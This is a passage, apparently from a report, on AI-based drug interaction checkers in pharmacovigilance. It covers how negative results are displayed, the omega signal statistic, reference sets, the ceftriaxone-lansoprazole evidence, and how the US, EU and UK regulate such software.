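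Pharmacy Times cites a more recent randomised trial, a 2026 paper by Shakarbaev whose title reports that AI-enhanced decision support reduced both medication errors and adverse drug events across a network of teaching hospitals. Counting both is the right design. How much the result supports an interaction model depends on whether the control group had an ordinary interaction checker, whether the people who judged the adverse events knew which group a patient was in, and how many of those events came from interactions.

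### Wording a negative result

An empty screen can mean several things, and a prescriber needs to know which one applies:

| What happened | Misleading display | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|
| The database lists nothing for this pair | "No interaction" | "No interaction listed in [database], updated [date]" |
| The model scored the pair below its alert threshold | "Safe" | "Below the alert threshold. The model misses about 3 in 10 interactions for drugs like this" |
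| One drug was missing from the training data | Nothing | "Not assessed: [drug] is too new for this model" |
| The model declined to answer | Nothing | "No reliable estimate. Ask a pharmacist" |

The message should name the database because the answer depends on it. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* looked up interactions for a common class of antidepressants. Drugs.com listed the most and Micromedex the fewest, so one database could flag a patient's combination when another does not.

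The best experimental support for a "not assessed" message is indirect. In the cases without alerts, Lyell and colleagues told students that nothing was checking their prescriptions and advised them to use the drug reference. The students missed 49% of the dangerous medicines in these cases, compared with 78% when they believed a checker was running and it failed. They were told to double-check in both conditions, and that general instruction evidently wasn't enough. A specific statement that nobody has checked this drug may therefore work better than a standing disclaimer, although the false alerts in the failed cases could explain some of the gap.

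Even on that reading, a "not assessed" message would only return users to missing about half of the errors. To do more than shift responsibility to the prescriber, the message needs to trigger a further check, such as a pharmacist's review.

Clinicians may also dismiss notices that the model has not assessed a drug pair. If a patient takes ten medicines and one is new to the model, nine pairs are unassessed. Clinicians would soon ignore nine separate notices, but they might read a single line beside the new drug's name.

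Developers could test such wording by slightly changing the 2017 experiment. They would remove the false alerts and, when the software has missed a dangerous drug pair, randomly show each prescriber a blank screen, "no interaction found" or "not assessed". They would then count how many of those pairs the prescriber catches.

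## What does a pharmacovigilance team need from a model?

A pharmacovigilance team can use a model that is usually wrong, because analysts check each flag before it affects prescribing. But the model's top suggestions must include more real interactions than the team's existing method finds, or include them sooner.

### From a report to a warning

After a spontaneous report arrives, staff convert the drug names and reactions into standard terms and merge duplicates. In some countries, they also judge whether the drug was the likely cause. In France, a pharmacologist assesses every report before it enters the national database (Barus, Schiro and colleagues, 2026, *Applying machine learning to pharmacovigilance data*). Software then looks for reactions reported more often than expected with a drug or a pair of drugs. Each excess is a signal, a possible causal link that someone needs to check.

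Analysts read the reports behind a signal, look for other explanations and may ask for a study of health records. The regulator can then close the case, keep monitoring it, order more research, change the product label, or restrict or withdraw the drug. For example, Japan's regulator, the PMDA, planned to use a nationwide database to study whether the timing and dose of domperidone, an anti-nausea drug, affect the risk of fatal heart rhythms.

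A model can help sort reports, detect signals or rank candidates for review. Most research concerns detection, and little of it has reached working teams. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* (Dimitsaki et al., 2024) reviewed 36 studies, mostly of health records, and found that 23 dealt with detecting drug reactions and only six tested their models in clinical settings. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) covers 23 models for patients on several drugs. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.553 to 0.9993, but none had been tested prospectively or in clinical use.

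### How many reports would be expected without an interaction?

The omega statistic compares observed with expected reports for a drug pair. The expected number is difficult to calculate, and Norén and colleagues showed how to do it in 2008. *Rhabdomyolysis associated with concomitant use of colchicine and statins* provides real counts for a known interaction. The antibiotic clarithromycin also interacts with simvastatin. It blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin builds up and can cause rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle.

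| FDA reports naming | Total | With rhabdomyolysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin, not simvastatin | 18,506 | 343 | 1.9% |
| Simvastatin, not clarithromycin | 41,108 | 4,266 | 10.4% |
| Both | 1,084 | 239 | 22.0% |

Without an interaction, each drug should add only its own extra risk to the background rate. The calculation is:

1. Convert the shares to odds, which gives 0.0189 for clarithromycin and 0.1158 for simvastatin. The background share is about 0.3%, judging by the study's other statistics, so its odds are 0.0030.
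2. Add the two drugs' odds and subtract the background once, because both include it. This gives 0.1317.
3. Convert back to a share: 0.1317 ÷ 1.1317 = 11.6%.
4. Multiply by the 1,084 reports naming both drugs. The expected number is 126.
5. Add a half to the observed and expected numbers and take the base-2 logarithm of their ratio: log₂(239.5 ÷ 126.5) = 0.92.

The published value is 0.91. An omega of 0 means that people reported the reaction as often as expected, and 1 means about twice as often. For aspirin with atorvastatin, the study's negative control, omega was −0.32, based on 244 reports where about 300 were expected.

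Teams usually call a result a signal only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero. Norén and colleagues approximate that lower limit as omega minus 2.83 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of reports naming both drugs and the reaction. For clarithromycin and simvastatin the lower limit is about 0.74, so the result counts as a signal. For a single report where 0.1 would be expected, omega is 1.3 but the lower limit is −1.5, so the result doesn't count as a signal.

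Sorting matters because duplicate reports of one patient can produce a signal. If a doctor, the patient and the manufacturer all report that single case and nobody merges the three reports, Omega rises to 2.5 and its lower limit to 0.9, which is enough for a signal. A model that finds duplicates reliably could help a team more than a slightly better detection statistic.

The result also depends on how the method assumes that drugs combine when they don't interact. If it assumed that such drugs multiply each other's odds instead of adding to them, it would predict about 456 rhabdomyolysis reports for clarithromycin with simvastatin. The 239 observed would then look like protection, and the method would miss a well-known interaction. Some patients in the clarithromycin reports probably also took other statins, which would raise the rate attributed to clarithromycin and make this problem worse.

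### Measuring what a team gets from the list

A team might be able to investigate 50 candidates a quarter, at three days each. It would then spend 15 days of work per real interaction if 10 of the top 50 were real, and nearly 38 if four were. Precision at the top of the list is therefore more useful to the team than AUROC, and the cut-off should be the number of candidates it can review.

The team should not count known interactions, since a list full of them would be accurate but useless. It should also count each drug pair only once. For example, DCSE's 50 highest-scoring new predictions covered only 20 pairs.

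Simple filters can shorten the list of predicted interactions before any ranking. *Literature Based Drug Interaction Prediction with Clinical Assessment Using Electronic Medical Records* started with 13,197 interactions predicted from laboratory data on liver enzymes. It kept only the 3,670 pairs that people had taken, based on the records of more than 800,000 patients, which removed 72% of the list. Five of the remaining pairs had a strong statistical link to muscle damage, including simvastatin with the allergy drug loratadine, at 1.69 times the risk expected from the two drugs separately. This filter could hide a pair that doctors are only beginning to prescribe, so the team needs to rerun it as prescribing changes.

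Measuring the time gained requires a different test. The developer reruns the model as if it were, for example, January 2015, then February 2015 and so on, using only the reports that had arrived by each date. For each interaction that later proved real, the developer counts how many months earlier the model first flagged it than the existing method did. Both methods must raise the same number of flags per month, because a method that flags more will usually also flag earlier. The model's other inputs need the same cut-off dates, since a current DrugBank entry may already list the interaction that the model is supposed to discover.

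A random hold-out can't show whether a model meets any of these needs. *Towards interpretable drug interaction prediction via dual-stage attention and Bayesian calibration* (Li et al., 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.947 for a model trained on FDA reports and several drug databases, with 10% of the data held out. The paper also describes a 2024 Bayesian signal-detection method whose AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.722 when its developers added information about the drugs' biological targets. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the method is worse, because the two teams were solving different tasks.

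### Reference sets

A team can't calculate precision or time gained without knowing which signals are real. Reference sets provide positive controls, which are known interactions paired with their side effects, and negative controls, which have no known interaction. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) presents CRESCENDDI, a large public set covering 454 drugs and 179 side effects. Its developers considered both each interaction's clinical importance and each drug's individual effects.

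A statistic that ignores what each drug does by itself can flag one drug's side effect as an interaction. When the pair is counted as a single drug, aspirin and atorvastatin have a strong association with rhabdomyolysis in the FDA reports, but atorvastatin without aspirin has an even stronger one. If every positive control for muscle damage contained a statin and no negative control did, a method that only recognised statins would score perfectly. That method would fail if negative controls such as aspirin with atorvastatin were added, while omega would pass both versions of the test. The choice of controls can therefore decide which method looks best.

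*Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* examined these criteria using 4,455 positive and 4,544 negative controls from CRESCENDDI and 9.2 million FDA reports. The evaluation could unavoidably use only controls that appear in those reports, so interactions nobody has reported don't count as misses.

About half of these controls are true interactions, a far higher share than on any real list, so precision measured on this set overstates the precision a team would get.

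The study also grouped related side-effect terms into broader medical concepts, which can change whether a method finds a signal. Suppose reporters describe the same heart problem with three different terms, and each term has two reports where 0.5 are expected. The lower limit of omega for each term is −0.7, which is not a signal. Pooling the terms gives six reports against an expected 1.5, and the lower limit rises to 0.5, which is a signal.

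Negative controls are hard to choose because a combination that seems harmless now may later prove harmful. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, which tests methods on single drugs, accepts a side effect as a negative control only if no drug in the same class has it on its label. A team could apply the same rule to both drugs in a pair, though this would leave fewer controls.

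Positive controls are also easier to detect than the interactions a team is looking for. Doctors already know that clarithromycin and simvastatin taken together can damage muscle, so they look for it and report it. Using only reports from before the warning appeared removes most of this advantage.

### Warfarin and bleeding in French reports

Barus and colleagues tested what a model could learn from reports about one well-understood problem, stomach and bowel bleeding in people taking the anticoagulant warfarin. They started with 2,025 French reports that named warfarin and kept 1,045 after excluding those with no age, sex or dose, among others. Of these, 591 described such bleeding and 454 described a reaction with no bleeding of any kind. They trained the model, a set of decision trees, to distinguish the two groups using the patient's age, medical history and other medicines.

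The model had an AUROC of 0.716 on the 262 reports held out for testing. It identified 118 of the 148 bleeding reports but also labelled 55 of the other 114 as bleeding. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 56% for labelling every report as bleeding. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.73.

The study did show that a model can recover sensible patterns from these reports. Age, earlier stomach or bowel disease, antiplatelet drugs and kidney problems most influenced its predictions, and cohort studies confirm that age, kidney problems and antiplatelet drugs raise the risk of bleeding.

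The model could not show which people taking warfarin are at risk of bleeding, because every patient in the data had already had a suspected drug reaction. For example, taking a second anticoagulant lowered the predicted chance of bleeding, although it raises the real one. The reports without bleeding included many patients who were switching between anticoagulants and had developed another reaction, such as a skin reaction. Barus and colleagues conclude that the model learned which factors are associated with reporting a bleed rather than which factors cause one.

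The data also included few reports of some of the most important interactions. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen are known to be dangerous with warfarin, but only ten of the 1,045 reports mentioned one, and none of those ten were in the test set. The model could not have learned anything about that combination or been tested on it. Since each report already states whether the patient bled, the model has no obvious role in sorting reports. Its possible use is to suggest new risk factors, which this study didn't test because it looked only at known ones.

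### Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole, from reports to cohort studies

Many hospital patients take the antibiotic ceftriaxone for pneumonia or a urinary infection with lansoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), which reduces stomach acid. According to NEJM Journal Watch, nobody routinely tests a combination for QT prolongation if neither drug is thought to cause it.

Tatonetti's group, which had built TWOSIDES, found the pair ceftriaxone and lansoprazole by searching 1.8 million FDA reports (*Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, 2016). They looked for reports of the heart problem itself and for indirect signals, patterns of other side effects that tend to accompany it. Government Technology's *Can Big Data Help Discover Deadly Drug Combinations* explains that they did the second search because an interaction can exist without any patient having reported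 it. The pair was one of eight candidates, and the group chose it for laboratory work.

Later researchers counted what happened to patients. Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, used records from 13 hospitals in Ontario, and Mitsuboshi and colleagues (2024) used a large Japanese hospital database. Each check dealt with a different doubt:

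| Doubt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signal reflects reporting habits | 1.6 million heart tracings from 380,000 hospital patients | On both drugs, the QTc was up to 12 milliseconds longer and 1.4 times as likely to exceed 500 |
| The patients' illnesses lengthened the QTc | Cells carrying the hERG channel, which most QT-prolonging drugs block | The two drugs together blocked it at concentrations that patients reach |
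| The checks would confirm any pair | Lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic with no signal in the reports | No significant effect in the records or the laboratory |
| A longer QTc may not harm anyone | 31,152 Ontario patients on ceftriaxone and a PPI | Ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest in 3.4% on lansoprazole and 1.2% on other PPIs |
| The result may be specific to Ontario | Japanese hospital database | Higher risk there too |

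The cefuroxime check is most worth copying, because without it nobody could tell whether the hospital records and cell tests could rule out a drug pair.

The 2016 results did not establish whether the drug pair was harming patients. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologist Dan Roden wrote that the results were not conclusive enough for doctors to tell patients to avoid the pair, according to Lab Manager's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*. More recent data support his caution about treating a longer QT interval as an injury. In *Cardiac Event Risk Similar Among Patients on One or Two QT-Prolonging Medications*, Bartelt, Sandberg and colleagues (2025) found similar rates of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm, in patients on one QT-prolonging drug and patients on two.

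Bai and colleagues addressed this by counting arrhythmias and cardiac arrests, and by comparing lansoprazole with other PPIs instead of with no PPI, so that both groups had a reason to take one. But the lansoprazole patients were more likely to have come from long-term care homes (15.3% versus 5.8%) and to have been in intensive care before taking the drugs (9.3% versus 1.9%). After weighting the groups to match on these and many other characteristics, the risk of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest was 1.7 percentage points higher with lansoprazole (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3), or one extra case for every 59 patients.

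The difference in deaths suggests that the true effect is smaller. Deaths were 7.4 percentage points higher with lansoprazole, more than four times the difference in arrhythmias and arrests. The proposed mechanism can't explain deaths without an arrest or arrhythmia, so the lansoprazole patients were probably sicker in ways that the records don't capture, and sicker patients also have more cardiac arrests. Bai and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the gap in deaths.

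Difficulty swallowing could be one missing factor. Lansoprazole comes as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth, and 11.2% of the lansoprazole patients had been admitted because they had inhaled food or fluid, compared with 2.6% of the others. The weighting included that diagnosis but not swallowing problems in general. To explain the whole result, a missing factor would have to be about 3.7 times as common with lansoprazole and raise the risk of arrhythmia or arrest about 3.7 times, beyond the factors already included. Swallowing problems alone seem unlikely to do this, though several smaller differences together could.

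Of the 126 events with lansoprazole, 118 were cardiac arrests, which can have many causes other than QT prolongation. Only eight were recorded ventricular arrhythmias, the type of event that QT prolongation causes. The records also didn't date the events, and the lansoprazole patients stayed in hospital nearly twice as long (a median of 12.6 days against 7.0), which left more time for an event to happen.

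Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole*, examined individual cases for the missing detail. Of 146 patients who died suddenly at a Japanese hospital over ten years, three had taken both drugs within a day of dying. None had a recorded ventricular arrhythmia, but staff found all three after the heart had stopped pumping, when an earlier arrhythmia would no longer be visible. All three had kidney failure. Without knowing how many patients took both drugs and survived, nobody can tell whether three deaths is more than expected. Harada and colleagues also note that the Japanese database study has the same main gaps as the Ontario study: no heart tracings or event dates.

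One study that seems to disagree, *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events*, doesn't test the pair because its patients who took a PPI took pantoprazole. It reports few emergencies after ceftriaxone and a rate similar to that of other antibiotics in the same class.

The interaction's effect on the QT interval is well supported, and an effect on cardiac arrest is likely but of uncertain size. A stronger study would record the date of each arrest and the heart rhythm before it, and compare patients who had similar trouble swallowing. MHLW's *研究報告の報告状況* (2025), a list of research findings from Japan's health ministry, includes the Japanese study under lansoprazole products for August to November 2024.

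Seven years passed between the 2016 paper and the first study of patient outcomes. A model that had flagged the pair six months earlier would have made little difference unless someone had also started the cohort study sooner. For a team in this position, a tool that speeds up the checks could be more useful than one that finds more candidates.

### Dismissing a real signal, pursuing a false one

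If a team wrongly dismisses a signal, patients keep taking the combination. If the interaction had caused the whole adjusted difference in Ontario, about 64 of the 3,747 lansoprazole patients would have had an avoidable arrhythmia or cardiac arrest. If it had caused only a quarter of the difference, the number would have been about 16.

A dismissed signal may also never return. When a frail 80-year-old with pneumonia has a cardiac arrest, doctors will usually blame the pneumonia and file no report. A team that closes a case for lack of reports should therefore record what other evidence would reopen it.

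Ranking by a model adds another way to dismiss real signals, because nobody reads the bottom of the list. Dimitsaki et al. count overlooking events that the AI did not flag as a form of automation bias. Checking a few low-ranked candidates at random finds very few of these signals. If 1 in 200 low-ranked candidates is real, a team that checks five a quarter will find one about every ten years. It would do better to check candidates just below the cut-off and those on which the model and the existing method disagree.

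A false signal wastes analysts' time, and it does more harm if it leads to a warning. Prescribing software turns warnings into alerts, and *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* reports that prescribers ignore more than 90% of alerts about QT interactions. It counts 268 drugs with a known, possible or conditional risk of causing a dangerous heart rhythm. Alerts for every pair of them would cover 35,778 combinations, and each unfounded alert makes the real ones easier to ignore.

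A false or exaggerated warning can also lead to worse treatment. *Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (Israel et al., 2025) repeats the Ontario mortality figure as one extra death for every 13 patients, which almost certainly overstates the effect of the interaction itself. A doctor who took it literally might withhold ceftriaxone from someone with a serious infection. Bai and colleagues instead suggest stopping lansoprazole if the patient doesn't need it, or switching to another PPI.

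The switch has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse, so it can be justified well before anyone knows how many cardiac arrests the pair causes. A regulator would need much stronger evidence to advise against combining two cancer drugs that have no substitutes.

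## What do regulators require?

Regulators judge software mainly by its intended use, so the same interaction model can fall under two sets of rules. If it warns a hospital pharmacist about a patient's medicines, it may be a medical device. If a drug company's safety team uses it to choose which signals to investigate, that use falls under the company's legal duty to monitor its medicines.

The example here is a pair-level model trained on DrugBank. It looks up the chemical structure of each drug on a patient's list and flags pairs that probably interact, with a score for each pair.

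### United States: exempt if a clinician can check the reasoning

US law treats software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
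3. **Recommendations:** it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Review:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are binding law. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but nonbinding guidance. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance.

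Under this guidance, ordinary interaction checkers can be exempt if the professional can review the basis for their output. The FDA's examples of exempt software include tools that find interactions using current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, and tools that give information about "known" interactions between drugs the user enters. The FDA also recommends that alerts link directly to a trusted source. Pharmacists count as health professionals. The same checker offered to patients would be a device, although the FDA does not enforce device requirements for all such software.

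A small change in what the software does can change its status, as these examples from the guidance show:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Device, because it gives a specific directive in an urgent situation |
| Predicts future heart and circulation events from blood pressure, smoking and similar data | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
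| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Makes the same prediction using genetic variants of unproven relevance | Device |
| Analyses the trace of a heart recording to detect an abnormal rhythm | Device |

A model that measures QT intervals from the raw heart tracing would therefore be a device, while one that takes the QT interval from a cardiologist's report might not be. A patient-level model that predicts drug harm over 90 days, like the Korean model, most resembles the third row.

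The example model analyses no images or signals, and its output counts as a recommendation if it leaves the decision to the pharmacist. A patient's drug list is ordinary medical information, though a chemical structure is harder to classify. The review criterion is the main obstacle. The FDA recommends that developers tell users, in plain language, what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built it, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation. Users should also be able to see how the software's logic applied to their patient.

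In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, and its developer describes its purpose, users and outputs. The software still counts as a device because clinicians can't tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A score of 0.85 for a pair that no label mentions has the same problem. A pharmacist can check a warning about CYP3A4 against two drug labels, but has nothing to check the score against. Displaying a shared enzyme or similar recorded pairs as the reason would satisfy the purpose of the criterion only if the model used them, and in the ColdDDI tests most models' predictions barely depended on such links. The example model is therefore probably a device unless its developer can show what drives each flag.

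The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions reviewable, because the user is unlikely to have time to check it. A pharmacist doing a planned medication review has that time, but a doctor treating a patient in an emergency may not.

The developer judges whether a product qualifies for the exemption, so no regulator confirms it in advance. After notice and a comment period, the health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

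More guidance is likely. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which would matter for interaction checkers built on language models (FDA, 2026). The agency is seeking comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, and the paper creates no duties. AI is also among the agency's priorities for device guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026). The agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so searches for the older term may miss these documents.

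### European Union: a device, with AI duties to follow

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Philips hospital software, that a function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. The case arose under an older directive, but the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, still treats such software as a device. EU law has no exemption for software that a clinician can review. A reference tool for looking up two drugs without any patient's data may fall outside the regulation.

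The Regulation's Rule 11 sets the risk class of software whose information professionals use for diagnosis or treatment:

| Worst likely result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

The example model would be at least class IIa. Some interactions are fatal, so an assessor could argue for a higher class. Under non-binding EU guidance on software, the class also depends on how strongly the information drives the decision and how ill the patients are. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the software goes on sale.

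The manufacturer must also produce a clinical evaluation covering the intended patients, and collect evidence after launch. If the manufacturer claims the model suits all adult inpatients, a notified body can ask for evidence on transplant patients and others whose risks differ. The manufacturer could narrow the claim instead. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid much of this process if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product is on the market.

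The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data that represent the intended patients and setting, technical records, human oversight and suitable accuracy. The Act is binding, but these duties have not yet started. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date, originally August 2026, applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. This includes interaction checkers of class IIa or above, so their developers should plan for August 2028.

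That plan could still change. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) reports that the political agreement behind the amendment to the EU AI Act also removes double regulation. Medical devices are an obvious candidate for this change because the Medical Device Regulation already covers risk management and testing. A developer needs to check which duties each law will impose before preparing two sets of documents.

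Organisations that substantially modify someone else's system or repurpose it for a high-risk use can take on a developer's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A hospital that connected a free research model to its prescribing system could therefore become responsible for the model's data, testing and records.

### United Kingdom: lighter device rules and strict hospital standards

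In Great Britain, the MHRA enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These are based on older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11, so much decision-support software falls into class I, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside assessment. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation.

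The example model could therefore need a notified body's approval in Dublin but only its maker's own declaration in London. In England it would also have to meet two NHS standards, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the software. Each requires a written safety case, a log of hazards and the steps taken to reduce them, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

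These standards suit interaction software well because they start from what could go wrong. A missing alert for a dangerous drug pair is an obvious hazard to log, and the hospital has to record how it will reduce that risk. But the standards set no minimum sensitivity. A safety officer could accept a model that misses half of the interactions involving new drugs, provided the log includes a reason, such as a pharmacist checking every new drug by hand.

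### Should software that a clinician can review be exempt?

The best argument for the US exemption is that it reserves regulatory review for software whose reasoning clinicians can't check themselves. Pharmacists can already look up the reason for an ordinary interaction checker's alert, so requiring clearance for such tools would add cost and could delay updates without telling pharmacists anything new. The exemption also gives developers a reason to explain their software, and the government can withdraw it from dangerous products.

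The DocNotes blog post *clinical decision support* (2026) accepts the principle but objects to how it will work in practice, because explanations vary in quality and people rely too much on machines. It argues that the 2026 guidance significantly expands the range of sophisticated software that can operate without FDA oversight, as long as developers call it "support", avoid urgent uses and explain it well enough.

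*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, disagrees that much has changed, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. The four criteria are the same, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under the 2022 guidance, giving a single recommendation was enough to make software a device.

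The strongest objection for drug interactions is that reviewing the basis of a recommendation protects patients from wrong alerts but not from missed interactions, which produce no recommendation to review. The FDA recognises this problem, and its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because nothing prompted the user. Yet its advice deals almost entirely with explaining the recommendations the software does make. In the experiment with Australian medical students, participants did worse with a checker that failed than with no checker, even though they had a drug reference at hand.

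The law depends on what the developer intends and doesn't require proof that clinicians review anything. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing.

The exemption therefore seems reasonable for a checker that searches a published list, but it suits a predictive model much less well. A sensible change would be to exempt predictive models only if their developers publish the models' sensitivity for new drugs and severe interactions.

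Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The rules would cover a university hospital that trained the example model on its own records, but not a vendor selling it to hundreds of hospitals.

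### Drug companies: the FDA's seven steps

Drug companies must by law monitor the safety of their medicines, whatever software they use. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers how they should justify an AI model for this work. It is not binding and was still listed as a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

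The draft covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including AI that companies use to meet their duties after approval. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks that don't affect patient safety. Software that only assigns incoming reports to staff might fall outside it, but a model that determines which interactions analysts investigate would be covered.

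Applied to the example model, the seven steps are:

1. **Define the question.** Which drug pairs involving the company's medicines should analysts investigate this quarter?
2. **Define the context of use.** The model ranks pairs, and analysts also consider the omega statistic and read the reports.
3. **Assess the risk.** This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.
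4. **Plan the evidence.** The plan describes the model, its data, its training and its tests, in more detail if the risk is higher.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results,** including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add data or controls, change the modelling approach, or restrict or abandon the use.

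The draft illustrates the third step with two hypothetical examples. In one, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full medicine vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. The consequences of an error are still high, but the model's influence is low, so the risk is medium.

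By the same reasoning, the interaction model's risk depends on how it is used. If analysts keep their existing method and the model only adds candidates, its influence is low and the risk is about medium. If a low score is enough to close a signal, the model's output alone determines that nobody reviews it, much like the model used to send participants home. Moderate evidence could therefore be enough for a company to use the model to add candidates, but using it to remove any would require far stronger evidence.

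The FDA would press a developer hardest at the fourth step. Test data should be independent of development data, for instance by coming from another health system, and the company must justify any overlap. When drug pairs are split at random, the same drugs appear in both sets, so a reviewer would have good grounds to ask for a test on new drugs. The FDA also wants confidence intervals for every performance estimate and, where people act on the output, tests of people and model together instead of the model alone.

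The draft covers calibration only briefly. It asks companies to explain any calibration, but it uses the term to mean adjusting a trained model's output, not checking whether its stated probabilities are accurate. It also asks them to describe the agreement between predictions and observed data. That could cover such a check, but a company could answer with just an AUROC unless a reviewer asked for more.

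Few FDA reviewers may see a company's documentation of a pharmacovigilance model before the model is in use, because companies generally keep records of their pharmacovigilance procedures for inspection rather than submitting them. Companies can discuss AI in pharmacovigilance with the agency through its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, but they can't use the programme to get advice on compliance. The FDA's draft guidance uses manufacturing as its main example of maintaining a model over time, and mentions the period after approval only briefly.

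If the company gives the model to prescribers, device law could apply to it as it does to any vendor. FDA (2026) issued final guidance on 20 October about apps that drug companies distribute for use with their prescription medicines. A checker from the maker of one of the drugs would also raise the question of whether it treats competitors' products the same way.

### European and international positions

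The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set out its views on AI in a non-binding reflection paper in 2024. The agency accepts AI for handling reports and detecting signals, and allows more flexibility for these tasks than in a pivotal clinical trial. For example, a model may continue to learn while in use. The company must validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include the model in its pharmacovigilance system, which inspectors can examine. EU pharmacovigilance law, however, is binding, so a company can't excuse a missed signal by blaming its software.

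Continued learning poses a particular problem in interaction prediction. If the team investigates only the pairs the model ranks highly, the new training data will consist mostly of those pairs, and the model may give even higher scores to drugs it already scores highly. A company that uses the EMA's flexibility on continued learning would need a fixed set of test interactions to detect this.

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. They are voluntary and much more general than the FDA's draft.

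The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and academics, addressed pharmacovigilance specifically in its 2025 Working Group XIV report. The report's principles include human oversight in proportion to risk, validity and robustness, transparency, privacy, fairness and clear accountability. It has no legal force, but companies often follow CIOMS advice because regulators help write it. A company following the report would have to name who is responsible for its model's ranking and decide how closely people must supervise the model.

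### Where the rules leave gaps

The regimes differ most in how they treat new patient groups, calibration and missed interactions:

| Rules | New patient groups | Calibration | Missed interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support (law, with final guidance) | Tell users where performance is untested | No specific request | Summary of validation results, with no required measure |
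| EU device law (binding) | Evidence for the intended patients | No specific request | Risk management, and reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act (binding, duties expected from August 2028) | Data that represent the intended patients and setting | Accuracy measures, which the developer chooses | Risk management, and oversight that considers automation bias |
| UK device law and NHS standards (binding) | Hazards in the hospital that installs it | No specific request | An entry in the hazard log |
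| FDA framework for drug companies (draft) | Independent and relevant test data | Agreement between predictions and observed data | Sensitivity is one of several suggested measures |
| EMA paper and CIOMS report (not binding) | Validation for the intended use | No specific request | Continued monitoring of performance |

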